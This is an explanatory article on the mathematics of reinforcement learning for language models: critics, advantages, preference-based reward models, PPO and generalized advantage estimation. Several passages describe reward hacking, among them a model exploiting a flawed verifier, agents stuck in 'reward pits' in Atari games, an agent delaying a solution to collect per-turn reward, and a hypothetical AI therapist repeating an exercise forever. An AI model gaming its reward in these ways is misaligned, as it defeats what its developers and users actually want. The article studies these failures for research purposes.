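# Learned critics, process reward models and critic-free methods in reinforcement learning for language models

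## Reward, value and advantage in the training of a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the better-scored behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after teaching the model to continue text (pre-training, on very large collections of documents) and to imitate written examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). It is used where nobody can supply the right next word but a person or a program can judge the finished answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives as typical cases a correctness score for a final answer, a human preference between complete responses, and a pass or fail from a set of software tests.

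A language model writes in tokens, which are words or word fragments. An answer can contain thousands of them but receive only a single score, which training must use to decide how much more or less likely to make each token. One approach trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score from a partial answer. A process reward model instead grades the intermediate steps. Critic-free methods use neither and compare several answers to the same prompt. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT brought reinforcement learning to language models at scale using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm with a critic. Critic-free methods now dominate, and Yang and colleagues find that methods that update on learned predictions remain largely unexplored for language models.

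Much of the debate over these methods concerns memory, noise and speed. But a critic or step grader also adds another learned model between the score and the update, and that model can be wrong. Where its output enters the calculation determines whether its errors only slow training or change what the language model is trained to do.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a problem as a decision process, in which a system in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In text generation, the state $s_t$ is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The language model is the policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, a rule set by the network's weights $\theta$ that gives each possible next token a probability. Appending the token produces the next prefix, and the episode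 ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit.

This decision process is unusual because its transitions are deterministic. Appending the same token to the same prefix always gives the same new prefix, whereas a robot that sends the same command to its wheels twice may end up in two different places. All the randomness is therefore in the policy, as Yang and colleagues point out. An experimenter can also return to any prefix and have the model finish the answer again, as often as the budget allows.

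In the usual set-up, the reward is zero at every token except the last, where the finished answer receives an outcome reward $R$. For mathematics and code, $R$ often comes from a verifier, a program that checks the answer against a reference solution or runs tests on it. For qualities that no program can check, developers use a reward model, a network trained to score answers, usually on human choices between pairs of them. Many systems also apply a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from those of a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the policy made before reinforcement learning began. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training on verifiable rewards often omits this penalty.

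### Return, value and advantage

The return $G_t$ is the total reward from time $t$ to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Discounting suits a process that never ends. In a written answer, it would give a correct 2,000-token solution a lower return at the start than a correct 200-token one, so practitioners generally set $\gamma = 1$. With no intermediate rewards, the return from every prefix of an answer is then $R$.

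The value of a prefix is the return to expect from it if the current policy writes the rest:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the next token is fixed as $a$ and the policy continues from there. Because appending a token has only one possible result, $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ equals the immediate reward plus $V^\pi(s_{t+1})$, the value of the longer prefix. The advantage is the difference,

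$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

and it measures how much better a token is than what the policy does on average from that prefix. All three quantities belong to a particular policy. They change as training changes the model, even if the task and the reward stay exactly as they were.

A small example will serve from here on. A model is solving a maths problem, and it opens with one of two steps, A or B, each with probability 0.5. (A step is really many tokens; treating it as one action changes nothing essential.) After step A the model reaches a correct answer 80% of the time, after step B only 20%. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. So $V(A) = 0.8$, $V(B) = 0.2$ and

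$$V(\text{start}) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5.$$

Step A therefore has an advantage of $0.8 - 0.5 = +0.3$ and step B an advantage of $-0.3$, although neither step receives a reward of its own.

In four attempts at the problem, the model might produce A-correct, A-correct, A-wrong and B-wrong. We can treat everything after the opening step as a second action, whose advantage is the reward obtained minus the value of the prefix before it.

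| Answer | Reward | Advantage of opening step | Advantage of the rest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-correct | 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| A-correct | 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| A-wrong | 0 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| B-wrong | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The sums in the last column come out as the reward minus $V(\text{start})$, and they must. Along any answer the intermediate values cancel, since each enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus:

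$$\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t) = R - V^\pi(s_0).$$

The reward determines how much credit or blame an answer receives in total, and the values determine how it is distributed over the tokens. In the third row, the opening was sound and something later went wrong, and the advantages are negative where it went wrong. A method that scores only finished answers cannot locate the error. For example, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in its simplest form subtracts the average reward of the four answers, 0.5, from each reward, so every token of the third answer gets the same $-0.5$, including those in the good opening.

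### The policy gradient

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so as to raise the expected reward. For one prompt, with $y$ standing for a whole answer, that quantity is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y).$$

The sum runs over every possible answer, which is far too many to enumerate. The way round this is an identity from elementary calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Hence

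$$\nabla J = \sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y)\,R(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The last form is an average over answers that the model itself writes, so a handful of sampled answers gives an unbiased estimate of it. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and

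$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Each term $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, called the score of the token, is the direction in weight space that makes that token more likely after that prefix. The reward sets how far the weights move in that direction. The formula does not require $R$ to have a known form or a derivative, so the verifier can be any program that returns a number.

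The estimate is noisy, however. If rewards are 0 or 1, every token of a correct answer gets a push upwards, good and bad alike, and wrong answers contribute nothing. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$, a number that may depend on the prefix but must not depend on the token chosen next. The subtraction leaves the expected update where it was, because at any prefix

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

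Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Pushing all tokens up in proportion to their probabilities therefore has no net effect.

The running example shows how much difference a baseline makes. Suppose one weight, the log-odds of A against B, controls the opening step. At even odds the score is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. The table gives the mean and variance of the gradient estimate from one answer, for four choices of the number that multiplies the score.

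| Multiplier of the score | Mean of the estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, no baseline | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Reward minus 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Reward minus 10 | 0.15 | 22.6 |
| Exact advantage of the step | 0.15 | 0 |

All four baselines give the same average push towards A. A baseline equal to the true value cuts the variance by more than half, while an absurd baseline of 10 makes single estimates nearly useless but doesn't bias them. Under these conditions, a badly trained critic makes training take more time and computing power but doesn't change the direction of the expected update.

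The proof assumes that tokens are drawn from $\pi_\theta$, the policy being trained. Large training systems often break this assumption by generating answers with separate software whose probabilities differ slightly from the trainer's, or with weights that are a few updates old. Lambert shows that the average score is then no longer zero, so the baseline adds a drift to the update that is unrelated to which token was better. In the example, suppose the generating copy opens with A 60% of the time while the policy being trained still does so 50% of the time. The average score becomes $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The expected update is 0.20 with no baseline, 0.15 with a baseline of 0.5, and $-0.8$ with the unrealistic baseline of 10. The negative update pushes the model away from the better step. One remedy is to reweight each token by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities.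 A more recent one, score centring, subtracts the average score under the generating copy from each token's score. Lambert reports that many leading laboratories quietly use it.

The other condition is that the reward in the formula is the reward actually obtained. Exact advantages did best in the table, but they aren't available in practice. A critic supplies estimates $\hat V$, which can be used to score the opening step as $\hat V(A) - \hat V(\text{start})$ before the rest of the answer is written. This is called bootstrapping, which means using the critic's prediction for a later prefix in place of the reward obtained. It removes the noise from everything that happens later in the answer, but it also lets the critic's errors into the expected update. If the critic wrongly estimates that $\hat V(A) = 0.1$ and $\hat V(B) = 0.6$, the expected update changes from $+0.15$ to $-0.125$, and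 training will favor the worse opening step for as long as the critic stays wrong. The same estimates would not have caused this error if they had been used only as baselines for the tokens written after A or B. PPO commonly combines the two uses through generalized advantage estimation, which has a parameter that controls how much to bootstrap.

### Ends, means and the limits of the comparison

The field's standard textbook treats rewards as primary and values as secondary, because values are predictions of reward and the only purpose of estimating them is to get more reward. Decisions are nevertheless based on values, according to the same passage, since a system that considered only immediate reward would never take a step whose reward comes later. Values are also much harder to determine than rewards, because the environment provides rewards directly, while values must be estimated repeatedly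 from experience.

A correct answer is the end, and step A has a value of 0.8 only as a means to it. If the verifier instead gave a reward of 1 for wrong answers, the value of step A would drop to 0.2 even though its text is the same. This distinction also explains the old advice that a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, because it may otherwise learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The advice is to put knowledge about useful means in the initial policy or the initial value estimates. Process reward models can conflict with this advice because they score individual steps, and whether they do depends largely on whether the score is used as a prediction of reward or as a reward itself.

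The analogy with means and ends is imperfect. People usually judge a means by what someone competent could do with it, whereas $V^\pi$ depends on what the current policy will do with it. An excellent opening therefore has a low value if the model regularly fails to complete it correctly. The reward is also only a proxy for what the developers want. They want good mathematics, but a model can sometimes obtain the verifier's 1 in other ways (reward hacking). Even in animals, reward and value are hard to distinguish, since a sweet taste might be a reward in its own right or a learned prediction of nourishment. Most importantly, "end" suggests something that an agent has in mind, but in ordinary training the outcome reward affects the model only as a multiplier in the weight update. The reward need never appear in any text the model reads, and the critic's prediction is an estimate for the training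 program to use.

### Three meanings of "effective objective"

People who ask what a training method "really" optimizes may have any of three things in mind, and the answers can differ.

The training objective is the quantity that the expected update increases. For the plain policy gradient, this is the expected reward, $J(\theta)$. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, it is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. Adding a baseline does not change this objective. Bootstrapping from a faulty critic does change it, as does an uncorrected mismatch between the copy of the model that generates responses and the policy being trained. In those cases, there may be no single quantity that the updates consistently increase.

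The implied reward is a property of the finished policy. For a given reward $r$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the policy that strikes the best balance between them has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Running this backwards from a trained policy gives the reward for which that policy would be optimal,

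$$r_{\text{implied}}(y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

In the running example with $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model is the original one, which opens with A or B with equal probability, and what happens after the opening step is held fixed. If training stops when the model opens with A 90% of the time, the implied reward favours A over B by $0.1 \times \ln 9$, or about 0.22. The true gap in expected reward is 0.6, and a policy optimal for that gap would choose A about 99.8% of the time. Stopping training early can therefore make the implied gap much smaller than the true one. The implied and true rewards can also differ because all prompts share one set of weights, or because some good answers were never sampled. Any policy that gives some probability to every answer the reference model could write is optimal for some implied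 reward, so the existence of an implied reward is no evidence that the model has a goal.

The pursued goal is an outcome that the trained model itself represents and acts to bring about, if there is one. When textbooks say that a reinforcement learning agent's goal is to maximize reward, they are stating the problem to be solved, not reporting what happens inside a trained network. Quite different policies can earn the same reward on the training prompts, so Yang and colleagues overstate when they write that the reward function directly determines what behaviours the policy will learn. The claim is even weaker when applied to goals. For example, three solvers might all open with step A on every training problem and earn the same reward. The first represents the correct answer and picks whatever step leads to it, the second has acquired a habit of writing A, and the third represents passing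 the check, which on these problems is easiest to do by being right. On a problem where step B works better, the first may switch while the second still writes A. If the verifier has a flaw, the third may exploit it. Their training rewards, or an implied reward computed on the training prompts, may not distinguish them, so telling them apart requires evidence from their behaviour in new situations or from inside the network.

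## Reward models learned from human choices

When no program can check an answer, the reward has to come from people, who are slow and expensive. Christiano, Leike and colleagues reduced the amount of human feedback needed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed non-experts pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained a network to predict the choices. The agent then learned from the network's scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it some complex new behaviours. Developers of language models adopted the method, replacing the clips with pairs of answers to the same prompt.

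### Fitting scores to choices

The usual model of choice, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer $y$ a score $r_\phi(y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the reward model. The probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(y_1) - r_\phi(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

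Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people choose the higher-scored answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(y_w) - r_\phi(y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. If the model scores the chosen answer higher by 1, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer lower by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the push to widen the gap is nearly three times as strong.

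Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted choices. The size of the differences depends on how consistently people choose. If three people in four prefer the first answer, the best-fitting gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A single choice shows which answer the person preferred, but not by how much. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100.

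*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement for language models, in which the reward model reads the prompt and the finished answer and returns one number. The reward models in the Atari systems instead scored every moment of play, and a clip's score was the sum of the scores for its moments. Scoring each moment creates more opportunity for an error in which the fitted reward for a moment includes what people expect to happen after it.

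### Choices that look ahead

Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot on a grid that earns a reward only in the top right corner. A person compares two clips, one in which the robot moves towards the corner and one in which it moves away. The robot doesn't reach the corner in either clip, so both have a total reward of zero and the standard model predicts an even split. But real people would mostly pick the clip in which the robot moves towards the corner. To fit these choices, the model has to assign some reward to squares near the corner, where the true reward is zero.

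Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward collected during the clip plus the value of the state in which it ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T).$$

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) then shows that if people choose in this way, the standard fitting procedure recovers the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward it was meant to recover. Suppose that both clips start in the same state $s_0$ and last one step, one ending in $s_1$ and the other in $s_1'$. The reward of the shared starting state cancels, so the person prefers the first clip with probability $\sigma(V(s_1) - V(s_1'))$. The standard model gives this probability as $\sigma(\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1'))$, where $\hat r$ is the fitted reward. The two expressions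 agree on every comparison only if $\hat r$ differs from $V$ by a constant.

This is their second theorem, and it assumes that people choose according to the logistic model with bootstrapped return. It also assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each state any score. Every comparison must be between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons must link all states, directly or through a chain. The proof also counts the reward of the state in which a clip ends, but the main text's formula for the standard model stops one state earlier and, taken literally, would make one-step comparisons uninformative. With longer clips, Marklund and colleagues expect the reward model to learn a mixture of reward and value.

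In the maths problem, openings A and B have values of 0.8 and 0.2. An annotator who knows these values and compares only the openings would choose A with probability $\sigma(0.6)$, about 65%. A reward model fitted to many such choices would score A higher by 0.6, the difference in value. If the annotator instead compared finished answers, one correct and one wrong, the fitted gap would be 1, the true difference in reward.

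The $V$ in the theorem represents the person's beliefs about the future, whether or not they are correct. If annotators wrongly thought that B was the promising opening, the fitted reward would favour B, no matter how much data the developers collected.

### A reward for being nearly there

Marklund and colleagues built a small example in which a reward model that also rewards promising states produces the worst possible behaviour, even though rewarding those states might seem harmless or even helpful because it guides the agent along the route a person would take.

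The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. An instrumental state has reward $-1$, and a terminal state has a large reward $M$. The agent can choose "move" or "stay". According to the equations in Marklund and colleagues' appendix, "move" takes it from the common state to the instrumental state with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise leaves it there. From the instrumental state, "move" always leads to the terminal state, and from there the agent returns to the common state. "Stay" keeps it in the common or the instrumental state. The terminal state doesn't end the process, and the aim is to maximize the average reward per step over an unlimited time.

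With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. Each round earns $20 - 1 = 19$ over an average of 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best any policy can do. Now suppose the reward model is correct except in the instrumental state, where it gives $+1$ instead of $-1$. Under this model, a full round earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. The agent that is optimal for this proxy therefore goes to the instrumental state and stays there, so its true average reward is $-1$, the lowest possible.

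The table compares the three simplest policies. In the last column, the reward model's scores are the full value function, shifted so that the common state scores 0. The instrumental state then scores 18.6 and the terminal state 19.8.

| Policy | True average reward | Average score, instrumental state at +1 | Average score, value used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
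| Always move | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | −1 | 1 | 18.6 |

The trap needs only a small error. Any score above about 0.2 for the instrumental state, 1% of the terminal reward, is enough to keep the agent there. Marklund and colleagues describe the error by a degree of conflation, here written $\kappa$ because $\beta$ already stands for the KL penalty. Up to scale and an added constant,

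$$\hat r = (1-\kappa)\,r + \kappa V_*,$$

where $V_*$ is the value function of the best policy. With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the optimal agent gets stuck once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.06. For much larger $M$ the threshold falls to about 0.01. Their first theorem is the general form of this result: for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the agent gets stuck if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. A third theorem covers the case in which the fitted reward is the value function itself. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent then gets stuck whenever $M$ is greater than about 1.01, which takes in almost every case where reaching the terminal state is worth the cost at all.

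The same value function would not cause this damage if it were used as a critic's baseline. The damage occurs because the agent receives the 18.6 as reward each time it is in that state.

Using advantages as rewards would also avoid the trap. Staying in the instrumental state has an advantage of $-1.19$, while moving on has an advantage of 0, so an agent rewarded with exact advantages would move on. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and co-workers showed in 2024 that exact optimal advantages preserve the best policies when used as rewards. But the 2024 work also found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantages.

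The trap arises in environments where the agent cannot often visit the states with high reward but can often visit states with high value and well below average reward. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in many such environments, but they have proved it only for the three-state example and leave a general theorem to future work. They also concede that their definition is probably too strict for real reward models, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

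*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* proposes to fix the problem during reward learning, by fitting the reward and value functions together and using bootstrapped return to model how people choose. If people do choose this way, a learner can infer their goals whatever they believe about the future. The comparisons must be varied enough, though, because one-step clips from the same state reveal only differences in value, as that state's reward cancels. Marklund and colleagues also warn that separating reward from value perfectly may be too difficult in practice, and in their example even a slightly imperfect separation is enough to cause the problem.

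### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

Marklund and colleagues take an example of a trained system from the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In the published version of their paper (2026), Marklund and colleagues cite a video linked by Ibarz and colleagues as the source of the example. In the video, the learned reward is high while the agent moves up the ladder.

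The behaviour at the ladder fits the theory, but human foresight may not be the cause. Ibarz and colleagues trained reward models on clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds of play, and most of the labels came from a program that compared the clips by their actual game score, without anticipating later play. The failures appeared when they froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent against it. In three games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, the predicted reward then rose steeply while the game score fell. The frozen models appear to have been trained on the program's labels. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing, since a model that learns from short clips can assign the reward for an event to the moments just before it. If so, the ladder shows what happens when a reward model rewards a means to an end, but it is weak evidence that human foresight caused the model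 to do so. Van Roy's notes attribute the case to human choices in the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues, which conflicts with the published paper.

The runs with human annotators are better evidence of how people contribute to these failures. Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors still favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This led to what the paper calls "reward pits", in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the annotators prioritised hitting the ball over scoring. The agent could then gain reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. These were single runs, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* the annotators' random mistakes and their wish to punish deaths also did harm, so it is impossible to tell how much of the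 failure came from anticipation alone.

### Finished answers and longer tasks

A language model that receives one score per finished answer is largely safe from this trap. Nothing remains to be written after the last token, so the value of a finished answer is simply its reward, and people who look ahead within the task make the same choices as people who don't. The policy also collects the score only once. It cannot earn more by lingering in a promising position, as the agent on the ladder could. (Some developers train value models on the same preference data to score unfinished answers, but there the anticipation is intended.)

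Judging finished answers still involves some prediction. A person who compares two programs, or two pieces of medical advice, usually chooses without seeing what happens when somebody uses them. A reward model fitted to such choices therefore learns to predict how good an answer will seem to a reader who hasn't tried it. If developers care about the result in use, the reward model can rank answers wrongly. Unlike the three-state trap, this defect doesn't require repeated visits.

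Agents that work over many turns are closer to the Atari case. After each turn much of the task still lies ahead, so a judge who compares single turns or short excerpts has to anticipate much of what follows, and the agent can often decide how many turns to take. Suppose a reward model gives 1 for each turn spent on the verge of a solution and 20 for the solution, which ends the session. If the session has a known limit of exactly 50 turns, the agent maximizes its reward by waiting on the verge until the last turn and then finishing. If the session instead has a fixed probability of breaking off after each turn, waiting one more turn earns 1 and risks losing 20. Waiting is then better whenever the probability is below 5%, and the optimal agent never chooses to finish. A single score for the whole session would remove the incentive to wait, as long as the score didn't rise with the number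 of promising moments.

Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. A reward model trained on excerpts from professional sessions might reward the AI for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, an early step in treatment. The rewards stop when a cured patient leaves, so a policy that maximized the learned score could repeat the one-minute exercise forever. The provider would notice and fix this fault, but the reward model might contain others like it. Schemes that give a separate reward for each reasoning step raise a related problem within a single answer.

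### Over-optimization

Reward models for finished answers are accurate on answers like those the annotators compared. But training moves the policy towards answers that get high scores, including some unlike anything in the data, where the scores are less reliable.

A variation on the maths problem shows how little error this takes. Suppose the reference model gets half its answers right, and one answer in 10,000 is wrong but written in an unusual style. The reward model gives that answer a score of 2, and scores every other answer accurately, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The optimal policy again multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization.

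| Penalty strength β | Share of odd answers | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.82 | 0.18 |

At first the true reward rises with the reward model's score. Then odd answers that the reward model overrates become prevalent, and the true reward falls below its starting point while the score keeps rising.

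Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in language models in 2023. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. The true score, given by the large model, followed a regular curve, which for reinforcement learning they fitted as $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are constants. A curve fitted to experiments cannot establish that the eventual decline is a structural guarantee, as Wang and colleagues call it, but later work they review found similar declines in other methods. For example, direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the choices without a separate reward model, also deteriorates, sometimes before one full pass through the data.

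More comparisons of the odd answers would correct the reward model in the table, but would not help with conflation, where the fitted reward is wrong even with unlimited data. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Otherwise, fresh labels on the agent's current behaviour exposed each loophole as the agent began to use it. In language models, according to Wang and colleagues, Wolf and co-workers found that repeatedly retraining the reward model slows over-optimization, but with a smaller gain each round. Combining several reward models also reduces over-optimization substantially.

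Wang and colleagues recently compared reward models that reason in writing before they give a score with versions that give only a verdict. The reasoning models consistently did better on validation tests, but their lead shrank, and often reversed, once a policy was trained against the reward models. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model will work when a policy is trained against it.

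## The value head in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a critic to turn the single score for a finished answer into a separate number for each token. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) used it to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages in a chosen style and to summarize articles. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, extended it to a wide range of instructions.

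The critic in these systems is a language model whose final layer, the value head, outputs a single number after each token instead of the usual probability for every possible next token. The critic can be a separate network, or the value head can be added to the policy's network as a second output.

### Sampling, scoring and the KL cost

A PPO step starts with a batch of prompts. The current policy writes an answer to each, and the training program stores the probability the policy gave each token. We write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy as it was when it wrote these answers, since its weights will change before the program has finished with the batch. InstructGPT's PPO run used 256,000 answers to about 31,000 different prompts, in batches of 512.

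The reward model or verifier then gives each answer its score $R$. The program also compares $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with the frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at every token and charges for the difference. For an answer of $T$ tokens, numbered from 0 to $T-1$, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} R & \text{if } t = T-1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

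InstructGPT set $\beta$ to 0.02. If training has doubled a token's probability, from 0.2 to 0.4, the penalty for writing that token is $0.02 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.014. If the policy gives each token in a 500-token answer 1.1 times the probability that the reference model does, the total penalty is about 0.95. That is nearly as large as a score gap of 1, at which people choose the better answer 73% of the time. The penalty for a single token is negative when the policy makes it less likely than the reference model does, but the average over the policy's own answers is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

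The KL penalty depends on the policy's weights, but PPO treats it as a constant, like the reward model's score. This doesn't change the expected gradient, because the omitted term is the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is zero for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias.

Some early systems changed $\beta$ during training. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes raised or lowered it by up to 2% per step to hold the divergence near a target, so the balance between the score and the divergence penalty kept shifting. Most later systems keep $\beta$ fixed, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), whose experiments used 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models.

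### What the critic predicts

The critic reads each prefix and outputs $\hat V(s_t)$, an estimate of the reward still to come:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\,R - \beta\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)} \;\Big|\; s_t\Big].$$

The value of a prefix is the expected score minus the expected KL penalty on the tokens not yet written, if the current policy finishes the answer. It excludes penalties on earlier tokens because the policy's later choices can't change them. The correct value for a prefix changes as the policy learns, so the critic has to keep learning too.

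InstructGPT's critic started as a copy of the reward model's weights. The reward model already takes text and outputs one number, and just before the end of an answer that number is close to the right prediction. It may be far off earlier in the answer, because the reward model was trained to score finished answers, not to predict how a particular policy will complete a partial one. An alternative is to start from the supervised model and add a randomly initialized value head. In *Lecture 4* of a course on these methods, Lambert describes this as needing fewer resources but being unstable early in training, and adds that many developers first train the critic alone for a while. Developers who use a verifier have no reward model to copy, so they need an approach like this one.

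OpenAI trained every InstructGPT policy, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, with a 6-billion-parameter critic. A larger critic would have had to be initialized from a larger reward model, and OpenAI found that training 175-billion-parameter reward models could be unstable. The critic isn't used to generate answers, so developers normally discard it after training.

There is little evidence on how accurate critics are early in training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) alternates PPO with retraining of the reward model and resets the critic each time the reward model changes. A summarization model with 1 billion parameters did better with more PPO updates between changes. The paper hypothesizes that this is because the critic is inaccurate early on, but each setting was run only once.

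### Generalized advantage estimation

The next task is to turn rewards and predictions into an advantage for each token. The simplest estimate compares the critic's predictions before and after the token, and adds any reward that arrived in between:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

After the last token no reward remains, so $\hat V(s_T) = 0$. (The discount factor is 1 here, as in InstructGPT.) If the critic is exact, $\delta_t$ is the advantage of the token. A longer estimate collects the rewards of $k$ tokens before it turns to the critic:

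$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_{t+k-1} + \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

When $D = T - t$ tokens remain, $\hat A_t^{(D)}$ uses every reward up to the final score, and the only critic term is the subtracted $\hat V(s_t)$.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average all these estimates with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each further token. For an answer of finite length, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write the average as

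$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k\,\hat A_t^{(k)}, \qquad w_k = \begin{cases} (1-\lambda)\,\lambda^{k-1} & \text{if } k < D,\\ \lambda^{D-1} & \text{if } k = D. \end{cases}$$

The weights add up to 1. The whole expression simplifies to a weighted sum of the one-token estimates,

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{D-1}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},$$

and a program can compute it in one pass from the end of the answer to the beginning, because $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat A_{t+1}$.

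In the running example, the attempt that opened with A and then went wrong shows the effect of $\lambda$. With an exact critic, $\delta$ is $+0.3$ for the opening and $-0.8$ for the rest. At $\lambda = 0$ the opening gets $+0.3$, its true advantage. At $\lambda = 1$ it gets $0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$, the same as under GRPO, although the rest of the answer still gets $-0.8$. The opening's advantage is negative here only because of what came after it. Four in five answers that open with A end well and give the opening $+0.5$, so its average over many attempts is still $+0.3$. With a low $\lambda$, training has less of this noise to average out, provided that the critic is accurate.

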